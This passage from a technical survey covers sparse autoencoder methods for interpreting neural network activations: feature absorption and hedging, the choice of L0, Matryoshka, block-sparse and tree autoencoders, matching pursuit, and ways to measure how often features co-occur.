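The similarity curve doesn't always have a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and its lowest point was not at the L0 that gave the best classification performance. The researchers recommend using the curve mainly to rule out L0 values that are too low, together with other tests where labels are available. Adjusting L0 automatically during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

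The method also assumes that the true directions are close to perpendicular. If a network gives related features similar directions, the correct dictionary may not have the lowest average similarity. Errors that affect only a small fraction of pairs also barely change the average. If absorption gave each of 32,768 latents one partner with a cosine similarity of 0.7, the average would rise by only about 0.00002, compared with an average of about 0.017 for random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

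The earlier spelling experiments pointed to a lower L0. The best single latent for each letter was most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values, so a single L0 may not suit every feature. These experiments used other autoencoders and a much narrower task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

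A *JumpReLU* autoencoder partly addresses this by learning a separate threshold for each latent and setting values below it to zero. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments, JumpReLU autoencoders reached roughly the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths. On Gemma-2-2B, they performed much better than BatchTopK autoencoders when L0 was high.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

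General features are the most vulnerable to absorption, because many specific features imply them. Bussmann and colleagues designed *Matryoshka autoencoders* to protect them. The latents have a fixed order, and training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested autoencoders,

Σ ‖h − ĥ₍ₙ₎‖² (one term for each chosen size n),

where ĥ₍ₙ₎ is the reconstruction from the first n latents only. The sizes might be 128, 512, 2,048 and so on, up to the full width.

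Suppose "dog" is among the first 128 latents and "spaniel" is not. If the "dog" latent is off for spaniels, the smallest autoencoder has nothing to replace it, so its error rises. The loss therefore favours a "dog" latent that fires on every dog. In a strict hierarchy, where the activations alone can't distinguish "spaniel" from "dog plus spaniel", the loss adds an assumption that general features should be useful by themselves. The assumption is reasonable, but it may not match how the network uses the features.

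In a synthetic hierarchy, a standard autoencoder showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered nearly the correct directions. Bussmann and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard autoencoder with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including the name "Lily". At 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent did so instead.

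On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption than standard ones, and their decoder directions were less similar to each other. They also did better on classification tasks and on removing a chosen concept, but their reconstruction was slightly worse and they took somewhat longer to train. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) likewise found in *SynthSAEBench* that Matryoshka autoencoders had better latents but worse reconstruction on synthetic data with known features.

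However, the smallest nested autoencoder is prone to hedging because it is very narrow. When none of the first 128 latents represents "spaniel", the autoencoder can reduce its error by including some of the "spaniel" direction in the "dog" latent. By the regression formula, the best amount to include is the share of dogs that are spaniels. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging.

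### Balancing the two errors

Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder direction, and hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply the loss of each nested autoencoder by a weight to try to make the two effects cancel. Setting every weight except the outermost to zero gives a standard autoencoder, and setting them all to one gives an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder.

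One experiment tested this on a parent feature with three children, each active on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner autoencoder had one latent. Absorption occurred when the inner autoencoder's loss had no weight, and hedging occurred when it had all the weight. A weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that this solution is nearly stable at that weight, but not that training would find it from a random start.

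When the three children instead fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight suited all three. The best weight, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one. Chanin and colleagues suggest that learning a separate weight for each latent might help.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768. The loss for the largest size had a weight of 1, and each smaller size had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next size up. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest size a weight of 0.32, was best for classification with few latents, for avoiding split features, and for disrupting one concept without affecting others. It also kept absorption low. Larger fractions did better on a test of removing spurious concepts, although that test should measure much the same property as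 the disruption test. They could not explain the difference.

These tests and the main comparison by Bussmann and colleagues used an L0 of 40. If the right value for Gemma-2-2B is nearer 200, all of these autoencoders probably also mixed features because their L0 was too low. The best balance could differ at a higher L0, where there is less pressure towards absorption.

The table summarizes how changing one setting affects each error, holding the others fixed.

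| Change | Absorption | Hedging | Mixing from low L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents | increases | decreases | can increase, because the right L0 is higher |
| Higher L0 | decreases | changes little | decreases until L0 is too high |
| Matryoshka loss | decreases | increases | unknown |

The top right entry comes from an experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*. With 25 latents for 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that were active. With 50 latents, the best L0 was 11. An L0 that suits a narrow autoencoder may therefore be too low for a wider one.

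### Newer remedies and a dispute over terms

Several papers try to reduce absorption without nested autoencoders. *C2R* (2026) argues that absorption occurs because the sparsity objective treats each input separately, so nothing requires similar inputs to use the same latents. The paper adds a penalty based on decoder directions and activity across a batch, and reports less absorption and splitting with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes learning the hierarchy among features explicitly.

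*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text. It reports consistently lower absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and better results on other tests. This approach seems best suited to features that often, but not always, occur together, since changing the surrounding text can't separate the word "short" from its initial S.

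Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the opposite error, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. They give each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is shared and the rᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors specific to each child. Suppose k children are active and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly at a cost of kλ. A single latent for v costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

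λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and three active children, this threshold is 0.375. A strong penalty can therefore remove specific features, whereas absorption in the original sense keeps them but makes the general latent unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also argue that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to α², or 0.25 here, if it fixes the first latent to the shared direction. Each additional latent then adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α². Matryoshka training protects general features, but it may therefore lose specific ones at a weaker penalty.

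The formula matched all 30 synthetic cases, but this test compared the losses of the two options directly, without training an autoencoder. In trained TopK autoencoders, the change occurred near the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. The paper also rules out hedging as an explanation for its Pythia-160M results because the latents' encoder and decoder directions were very similar. But hedging affects both directions about equally, so we would expect this similarity if hedging were present.

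### Choosing a width, an L0 and a loss

The best width depends on which features matter. A narrow autoencoder has less absorption, but its latents contain parts of the features it leaves out. For models the size of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging measurements suggest using more than 4,096 latents. One way to test a width is to add a few dozen latents, continue training, and measure how much the old ones change. If they change a lot, the autoencoder is too narrow. If they hardly change, it is worth checking for absorption before adding more, using words or other labels that identify the general features.

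L0 should be chosen separately for each width. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training is safer, because autoencoders that start too low may not recover. A sweep of L0 values shows where decoder similarity begins to rise sharply, and classification tests can help choose a value just above that point. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose between dictionaries at a low L0, because the wrong dictionary can have the smaller error.

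*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that, of the reconstruction and sparsity terms in the loss, only the reconstruction term relates directly to the network's behaviour. But hedging also lowers reconstruction error, so choosing a loss that favours reconstruction can encourage hedging.

The usual penalty on the sum of latents discourages some hedging between positively correlated features, but it also shrinks the latents. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured about 25% shrinkage at an L0 of 22. Adding a penalty on the squared latents made training more stable, but L0 rose above 200 and the active directions became nearly linearly dependent, so the autoencoder did not separate the features well. Penalizing each latent by a different amount was unstable when features had similar directions.

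BatchTopK makes it easy to set L0 exactly, which is useful for a sweep. JumpReLU is a better choice when features need different thresholds or when L0 is high. A Matryoshka loss suits studies of general features. Reducing the weight of its smaller autoencoders should limit hedging, and a fraction near 0.75 can serve as a starting point. A standard loss may be preferable for studying rare, specific features, since absorption mainly damages the general latents. The specific latents will still fire in the right places, but their directions may include the general feature, so adding one of these directions to an activation could change both the specific and the general feature.

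## Using groups of directions as the unit of decomposition

An ordinary sparse autoencoder breaks activations into single directions, whatever its width, L0 or loss. Some concepts may not fit this form because they vary continuously, such as the orientation of a line, the temperature or the time of year. A network may place the values of such a concept along a curve. Curves and smooth surfaces of this kind are *manifolds*, and they take up only a few of the layer's dimensions even when they bend. An alternative is to decompose activations into *blocks*, small groups of directions that switch on and off together.

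### How single directions cover a curve

Suppose a layer represents wind direction as a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Two perpendicular directions can describe every point if their values can be negative. An autoencoder's ReLU latents can't be negative, so two of them reach only the wedge between their directions. Covering the whole circle takes at least three latents, with up to two active at a time.

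Sparsity then favours using many more latents. If only one latent may be active, four evenly spaced latents leave an average squared error of 18%, while twelve leave 2.3%. If two may be active, three latents can reconstruct the circle exactly, but the sum of their values averages 1.65, compared with 1.02 for twelve latents. The usual penalty on this sum therefore also favours extra latents, each covering a short arc.

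Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold:

- In *capture*, the same few latents fire for every point, and their directions span the space that the manifold occupies.
- In *shattering*, different latents fire in different regions, with almost no overlap.
- In *dilution*, many overlapping latents fire, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

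They prove that an ideal sparse decoder achieves capture if the reconstruction error is small, the dictionary contains J directions spanning the manifold's J-dimensional space, and coherence is below 1/(2J − 1). This is the classical coherence condition with J in place of k. For a circle, J = 2, so the limit is ⅓. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such directions or that a one-pass encoder selects them.

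In synthetic tests with 512 latents in 128 dimensions, capture was best when about four latents were active. Lower L0 values caused shattering and higher ones caused dilution.

### Curved concepts in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as an age, a temperature or a day of the week, and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the arrangement of the activations affects the model's behaviour.

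They trained five types of autoencoder on this layer, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions and L0 values from 64 to 256. They analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the selected latents reconstructed. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution.

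Individual latents often responded to a limited range of values. To represent years, most autoencoders had some latents that indicated the decade and others that fired on years with the same last digit. A latent for years ending in 7 may not be a fragment of a larger concept, because a network could use the last digit separately. A curve also doesn't prove that the network treats its points as one concept, since co-occurrence alone can arrange separate features in a circle, as with the months.

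If an autoencoder has already spread a manifold over many latents, we can try to group them afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, a tool from physics that gives each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling measures how strongly the two latents' firing is related after accounting for their firing rates and all the other latents. Couplings are positive between latents that capture a manifold together and negative between latents that shatter it, because those rarely fire together. Separate features that exclude each other, such as two breeds of dog, would probably have negative couplings too.

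In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, both Ising couplings and simple co-activation rates separated the three groups, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole autoencoder, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless regard grouping latents after training as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

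### Why block sparsity matches a sum of manifolds

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the grouping into the autoencoder. Its *sum-of-manifolds model* assumes that each activation is the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds, plus noise, and that each manifold lies in a subspace of small dimension J. A manifold can have few intrinsic dimensions and still need a large J. One number is enough to describe a position on a helix, but the helix spans three dimensions, and a more complicated curve can span many more.

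A decoder then has to find which manifolds are active and where the activation lies on each. Sparsity is a suitable assumption for the first task because few manifolds are active, but not for the second, because a point on a circle generally has no zero coordinates.

Fel and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose there are N blocks, each active with probability p. The J values of an active block are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V, and the noise has variance σ² in each dimension. An active block contributes ln(p/V) to the log probability, and an inactive one contributes ln(1 − p). The most probable explanation of h therefore minimizes

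½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² ln((1 − p)V/p).

The penalty counts active blocks, regardless of how many values inside them are nonzero. It also stays the same if we rotate the coordinates within a block, so the method identifies a subspace but not particular directions inside it.

The formula also shows a weakness of blocks, because its penalty favors merging separate features that always fire together. With p = 1% and a ball of radius 3, the penalty is about 9.3σ² for one three-dimensional block and about 19.2σ² for three separate directions. The difference is the same whether the three directions belong to one curved concept or to three such features. The derivation doesn't account for features that fire together, because it assumes that blocks fire independently. The exact value of λ also depends on the units, since the calculation compares a probability with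 a probability density.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Minimizing this expression exactly is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call *block-sparse featurizers*. Each reconstructs h as a sum of block contributions D_g a_g, where the columns of D_g are the directions of block g and a_g contains its J values, which can be negative.

- The *Vanilla* version has separate linear encoders and decoders. It keeps the K blocks with the longest a_g and sets the others to zero, as a TopK autoencoder does with single latents.
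- The *Grassmannian* version also keeps the K longest. It makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses them for reading as well as writing, with one learned scale factor for the whole autoencoder.
- The *Group Lasso* version applies the block soft-threshold, with a learned threshold for each block, and penalizes the lengths of the blocks' values.

We interpret an active block using the length of a_g, which measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position of D_g a_g, which shows the form the concept takes. The coordinates within a block are arbitrary, so Fel and colleagues apply PCA to each block's contributions before plotting them.

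### Recovering known manifolds

They first tested the three versions on synthetic data with 128 known factors in 128 dimensions. Half the factors were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each sample was a noiseless sum of four factors chosen uniformly at random. They matched each factor to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the factor's contribution that block reconstructed.

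The block methods reached an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible for a decoder that is given the active subspaces. A TopK autoencoder reached about 0.53, even though the test allowed it as many latents per factor as the factor had dimensions.

This test can show that block methods work when their assumptions hold, but not that those assumptions hold in a network. The data were sums of low-dimensional manifolds with independent supports, and each method used its best settings from a sweep. The Vanilla version, for example, used four active blocks, the true number of active factors.

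Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, independently tested the Grassmannian version on the same type of data. They used 256 blocks of three directions each, with four blocks active, and also created a dataset in which some concepts tended to fire together. The table gives the average R² in both studies.

| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated |
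|---|---|---|---|
| Single latents | about 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped after training (best method) | not tested | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The two studies scored single latents differently, so those figures aren't directly comparable. In the second study, blocks outperformed grouping after training by 0.12 on independent data and by 0.18 on correlated data. Grouping after training relies on which latents fire together, so it can merge separate concepts that co-occur.

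### Splitting and merging

Blocks reduce the fragmentation of manifolds but don't eliminate it. Across ten training runs, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some curved features needed two blocks, and others weren't well recovered even with eight. The affected features varied from run to run, and a single block captured each feature well in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't prevent splitting. Allowing eight active blocks, twice the true number, made every feature split.

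When two blocks shared a feature, they usually held nearly perpendicular parts of it. They began learning the feature at about the same time, then moved apart as each came to represent the parts the other didn't capture. Jerpelea and Ananthram can't fully explain this, but they use the pattern in a new selection rule, *Tournament Top-K*. The rule goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already selected. On the correlated data, it raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

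Like Schnass's conditioning theorem, the rule assumes that similar directions don't need to be active together, so it has the same difficulty with pairs such as Christmas and December.

Features also merged in some cases, with one three-dimensional block explaining up to three separate line features. Blocks of different sizes should help, and Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks could lower the loss if each feature had a block of the right size. Training never produced this arrangement. Larger blocks tended to have longer values and were selected too often, while correcting for size caused the smallest blocks to be selected too often. Once a feature had settled in a block early in training, moving it would have temporarily raised the loss.

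### How large should a block be?

Reconstruction error can't be used to choose the best block size, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore measured *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. These bits encode which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Identifying a block takes fewer bits than identifying each of its members, as in the earlier count for groups, but every extra value adds bits.

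They trained 288 featurizers, with block sizes from 1 to 32, on the final layer of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. For the main comparison, they allowed an error of 20% of the variance, because coarsening the activations by that amount hardly affected image classification or segmentation. Depth estimation needed an error of about 10% or less.

The Grassmannian version had the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. For the Vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes as good as blocks. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular size.

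Even the general advantage of blocks depends on the comparison. Each curve keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as block size changes, so the single-direction code has only a third as many directions and active values as a code with blocks of three. The description length includes the bits needed for the extra values and directions, but a comparison with the same total number of directions would be more informative. The calculation also treats every combination of active blocks as equally likely. A code that used co-occurrence could describe an ordinary autoencoder's related latents in fewer bits, which might reduce the advantage of blocks.

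Fel and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions concepts use. When they gave each block 16 directions, the average *stable rank* across blocks was about 3. Stable rank mainly counts directions that are almost as strong as the strongest one. *Effective rank* gives more weight to weaker directions, and by that measure blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions used roughly 10 of the 16. The conclusion that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional therefore depends on how much weight the weaker directions are given.

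### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers had already studied in detail how InceptionV1, an older image classifier, detects curves. Its early layers contain neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. Sparse autoencoders find additional latents that fill most of the gaps between those ranges. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 directions and found a single block that stayed active for curves of every orientation.

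As a curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution traces a closed path. This path is a sum of parts that complete one, two, three or more cycles per turn. The first three parts accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second repeats every 180°, which may explain why some curve neurons respond equally to opposite orientations.

Parts like these could also come from noise, so the researchers replaced everything except the once-per-turn part with random noise of equal strength and passed the result through the same block. The second and third parts then each accounted for only about 0.04% of the variance. The pattern therefore comes from the network's response to curves. However, this test doesn't show that later layers use the block as one unit.

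A small fixed block size also fits this result poorly. Each repeating part needs a sine and a cosine, so the first three parts occupy six dimensions. If the sine and cosine in each part contribute equally, a three-dimensional block could hold at most about 68% of the variance. Blocks of three may be a good average for DINOv3, but they would split this concept. Blocks of 16, however, would be large enough to merge simpler concepts.

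### Evidence from other vision models

Fel and colleagues found other signs that blocks can be useful in DINOv3. A single block detected image classes better than a single latent, and maps of where blocks fired were smoother. When they rendered twelve objects under a moving sun, one block's length followed the brightness of the scene whichever object was shown. They chose this block because it varied with the lighting across those same images, so a test on new scenes would be stronger evidence.

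In SDXL, an image generator, changing the values inside a "pretzel" block produced different images of pretzels. This shows that the block affects the output, but not that the network needs exactly this grouping.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model of images and text, and found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove many blocks at once to see a feature's effect on the output.

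None of this work tests block featurizers on a language model. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B, so blocks might be useful there too. But Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, because its concepts may be hierarchical or depend on order in time.

### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) use labels to encourage each concept to stay in one block. They start from the Vanilla version and train it on DINOv3's activations for COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. For each object category, they initialize one block with the strongest directions in the activations inside that category's outlines.

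After a period of ordinary training, they select a block for each category and add two losses. One rewards the block for reconstructing the difference between activations on the object and on the rest of the image. The other rewards it for responding more strongly on the object than elsewhere. Training adjusts the weights of these losses automatically. The outlines aren't needed after training.

Chang and Krutsylo evaluated the blocks by taking the image regions where each responded most strongly and using a language model to check whether pairs of them shared a specific object, part or material. The model wasn't told which method had produced the blocks. With 75 blocks per method, pairs matched 93.4% of the time for the guided blocks, 83.4% for SLiCS (another supervised method) and 67.9% for Vanilla blocks trained with the same two object losses. The gap of about 25 points between guided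 and Vanilla blocks therefore comes from the initialization and the automatic weighting, since both used labels.

The benefit extended to categories that had no labels in training. For each category, the researchers used separate data to choose the best block. The chosen blocks detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2% for Vanilla blocks. Both gave false alarms on about 5% of other crops.

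Guidance makes blocks correspond more closely to categories people have named, but those categories may not be the units the network uses. As with feature anchoring, the labelled activations also include whatever usually accompanies a category, and subtracting the background removes only part of it. For most comparisons, the study used only 75 blocks, far fewer than a typical dictionary contains, so that reviewers could check every one.

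### Giving each latent a parent

All the directions in a block become available together, but hierarchical concepts need latents that can be active only when a parent latent is. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines blocks with this dependence. A small ordinary autoencoder learns general latents, and each general latent has its own even smaller autoencoder for more specific ones. The smaller autoencoder works in a low-dimensional subspace and runs only when its general latent is active. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent a category such as "dog" with one direction and its members with a separate small subspace.

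*Tree SAE* instead arranges latents in two or four levels and gives each latent at most one parent, on an earlier level. If the parent is off, the child is set to zero. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, much like a Matryoshka autoencoder's loss.

The method adjusts the tree during training. It periodically finds latents that have stopped firing and assigns them to parents whose inputs still have large errors, which gives these latents another chance to learn a feature.

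The parent rule prevents complete absorption, because a "spaniel" latent can't fire while "dog" is off. Partial absorption is still possible, since the "dog" latent could fire very weakly and still allow "spaniel" to fire. The first-level loss discourages this but can also cause hedging, for the same reason as in Matryoshka autoencoders.

The paper also shows that firing patterns alone are weak evidence of a hierarchy. One latent for times such as "morning" and "today" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, though their meanings were unrelated. The paper therefore also requires the parent's and child's decoder directions to both be similar to the direction of a linear probe trained to detect the child's firing.

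The tests used autoencoders with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka autoencoders, and much less than TopK ones. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than both and found many more parent–child pairs that met the two requirements. This last comparison is biased toward the tree design, which enforces one requirement and trains for the other. Hedging could also improve the score by adding some of the child's direction to the parent.

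The strict structure left more latents permanently inactive than other designs did, and some learned pairs were still unrelated. A tree also allows only one parent per latent, so a feature that belongs under two parents needs two copies or loses one of the links.

### Matching pursuit

A *matching-pursuit autoencoder* chooses latents one at a time, without specifying parents, so each choice depends on the earlier ones. The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) works like orthogonal matching pursuit, but after each step it only subtracts the newly selected latent's contribution from the unexplained part of h, without refitting the earlier values.

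The remainder is then perpendicular to the direction just selected. The method therefore suits hierarchies in which parents and children have perpendicular directions, while siblings may have similar ones. For example, it can select "dog", subtract its contribution, and then look for the breed in the remainder.

On synthetic data with 20 features in a two-level tree, standard and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders sometimes avoided it but distorted the similarities between siblings. The matching-pursuit version recovered the whole tree when siblings had inner products of 0 or 0.3, and got worse at 0.6 and 0.9. The 20 features had 20 dimensions available, so superposition wasn't necessary.

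On four vision models, the matching pursuit autoencoder reconstructed activations better than the other autoencoders at the same L0. In models trained on both images and text, it also found more latents that responded to both. Its dictionaries contained more similar directions overall, but the latents it selected for any one input were less similar to each other.

The results on language models are much less favourable. In the Tree SAE tests on GPT-2 small, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but it showed more absorption and splitting than even a TopK autoencoder, and its latents were harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a similar pattern in SynthSAEBench, where matching pursuit improved reconstruction by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features better.

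Greedy selection can favour composed latents. Suppose h is the sum of perpendicular unit directions for "dog" and "spaniel", and the dictionary contains both directions as well as their sum rescaled to length one. The inner product with h is 1 for each separate latent and 1.41 for the combined one, so matching pursuit selects the combined latent first and leaves no residual. Matching pursuit recovers a hierarchy only if training has already produced separate directions for its levels.

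Another possible problem is that matching pursuit learns duplicates of strong features, because it can use the copies to fit noise without added penalty (*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, 2026). It is also slower, because selecting k latents takes k sequential passes through the encoder (*Shaped SAEs*, 2026).

### Choosing between directions, blocks and trees

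A single direction is the natural starting point for a concept that is either present or absent. If the concept has a measurable value, such as temperature, we can vary that value while keeping the rest of the input as similar as possible. We then compare how many principal components and how many autoencoder latents are needed to reconstruct the resulting activations with the same accuracy. If three components are enough but the autoencoder needs twenty latents, a block may give a much simpler description.

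We can also check whether the proposed block combines separate features. If activations on texts that mention both January and July contain the sum of the two months' contributions, separate features are a better explanation than one angle, because a single time of year can't be both months. For other concepts, we can look for inputs on which only part of the block varies, or change one part and see whether later layers respond to it separately.

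Comparisons of block sizes should keep the total number of directions and the number of active values the same. Several training runs are necessary, because a concept that occupies one block in one run may be split across several blocks in another. For vision models, blocks of two to four directions are a reasonable first choice, with larger blocks for concepts such as curve orientation. Labels can help find particular objects, but using them assumes that those objects are useful units.

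For language models, single latents are still better tested than groups, and latents that appear to cover the same variable can be grouped after training. If general concepts matter most, Matryoshka and tree autoencoders are both options, since there is evidence that they reduce absorption. A tree also makes parent–child links explicit, but it is suitable only if children almost never occur without their parents, because its strict rule would hide the exceptions. Matching pursuit is better suited to reconstructing data accurately with few active latents than to making each latent interpretable.

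## Testing a decomposition on known and real features

Suppose two features usually fire together, and an autoencoder has a single latent for their sum. This latent is an error if the aim is to separate properties of the data, but it may be an accurate description of how the network represents those properties, because the network itself may store them together.

### Properties of the data or features of the network

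People who want to detect or edit a particular property have good reason to choose the first aim. For example, a threat monitor has to detect threats made without the usual angry language. A latent that merges threats with angry language fails at this, regardless of how the network stores the two properties.

The argument for the second aim is that a layer may not represent features separately. If a narrow layer keeps only the sum of two correlated features, as in the toy models described earlier, no decomposition of its activations can separate them, so a latent for the sum is the right answer.

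Two experiments help settle the matter in a particular case. The first tests whether the layer stores the difference between features 1 and 2. We collect inputs with only feature 1 and inputs with only feature 2, matched as closely as possible in other respects, and train a classifier to tell their activations apart. If even a flexible classifier does no better than chance on new inputs, the layer has probably merged the features. The second tests whether later layers use the difference. We add a small multiple of w₁ − w₂ to the activations and compare the effect on the output with that of adding a random vector of the same length. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features in a similar way, treating a successful probe as support for only a weak claim and requiring an intervention for claims about the network's computation.

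A merged latent is wrong by either standard if the layer stores the difference between the merged features and later layers use it. If the layer stores the difference but changing it has no effect, whether the latent is wrong depends on the standard. It misses information in the layer, but it may still adequately explain the behaviour the experiment measured.

### Measuring co-occurrence

To find pairs that need this kind of test, we first measure how often features fire together. Suppose that in a million tokens of text, two features fire 10,000 times each, and 5,000 times together. If they were independent, we would expect 10,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 100 joint firings, so they co-occur 50 times more often than independence predicts. The correlation between their on/off values is

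(0.005 − 0.01²) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

This is also called the *phi coefficient*. The table compares this pair with a parent and child in a strict hierarchy.

| | Equal pair | Parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| Times each fires | 10,000 and 10,000 | 100,000 and 10,000 |
| Times both fire | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected under independence | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ratio to expected | 50 | 10 |
| Correlation | 0.49 | 0.30 |
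| Share of each feature's firings that include the other | 50% and 50% | 10% and 100% |

The parent and child have the lower ratio and correlation, even though the child fires only when the parent does. Only the last row shows this hierarchy, so both shares are worth reporting for every pair.

The ratio is unreliable for rare features. If two features each fire 100 times in a million tokens, the expected number of joint firings is 0.01, so a single joint firing gives a ratio of 100. Tokens from the same document are also not independent, because one long article about dogs can contain hundreds of joint firings. Resampling whole documents gives more accurate error bars.

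Co-occurrence counts also depend on the unit of text. Features for "January" and "February" rarely fire on the same token but often fire in the same document. Interference depends on the features present in a single activation, so token counts are the relevant measure. Document counts mostly reflect shared topics.

### Comparing co-occurrence with cosine similarity

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) combines co-occurrence and cosine similarity in a measure called *effective interference*. For two latents, it is the product of their cosine similarity, the rate at which both fire, and the average product of their values when both fire.

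If every active feature has a value of 1, the equal pair in the table with a cosine of 0.3 has an effective interference of 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0015. Two independent features with the same firing rates and a cosine of 0.9 have an effective interference of 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009. The effective interference is therefore about 17 times as large for the pair with less similar directions.

In language models, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that latents that tend to fire in the same documents also point in similar directions, and that they form regions, including one for code and mathematics. Of five measures of co-occurrence, the phi coefficient best predicted this arrangement. In GPT-2 small, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* found clusters of latents that fire together and jointly cover a subspace representing something interpretable, such as position within a web address. These clusters were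 especially common in small autoencoders.

Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of autoencoder on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40. During training, the overlap between directions increased across the dictionary as a whole, while effective interference fell from an early peak. This makes sense because overlap between latents that never fire together doesn't affect reconstruction. In autoencoders with shared encoder and decoder directions and no offsets, the pairs of latents that interacted most had cosines near zero or below. When the encoder had its own directions, many such pairs had positive cosines. In these autoencoders, interactions between latents, counting positive and negative ones together, came to roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction.

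The language model was the same in every case, so the cosine between two latents partly reflects the design of the autoencoder. Costa and Tolooshams also warn that effective interference does not describe interactions between the true concepts and that it changes if the autoencoder splits or absorbs features.

The average co-occurrence rate over all pairs of latents is not useful for testing a decomposition. A TopK autoencoder with 40 active latents has exactly 780 active pairs on every input, so its average rate depends only on k and the number of latents.

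### The circularity problem

When we measure co-occurrence through latents, the errors that co-occurrence caused during training affect the measurement. Absorption is one such error, which *Broken Latents* demonstrates in a toy model. If absorption happened to the parent and child in the table, the parent's latent would fire 90,000 times and the child's 10,000 times, but never together. The measured correlation would be −0.03 instead of 0.30. If the true directions are perpendicular, the learned ones would have a cosine of 0.71, because the child's latent also contains the parent's direction. Someone who looked only at the latents would wrongly conclude that the features have similar directions and never co-occur.

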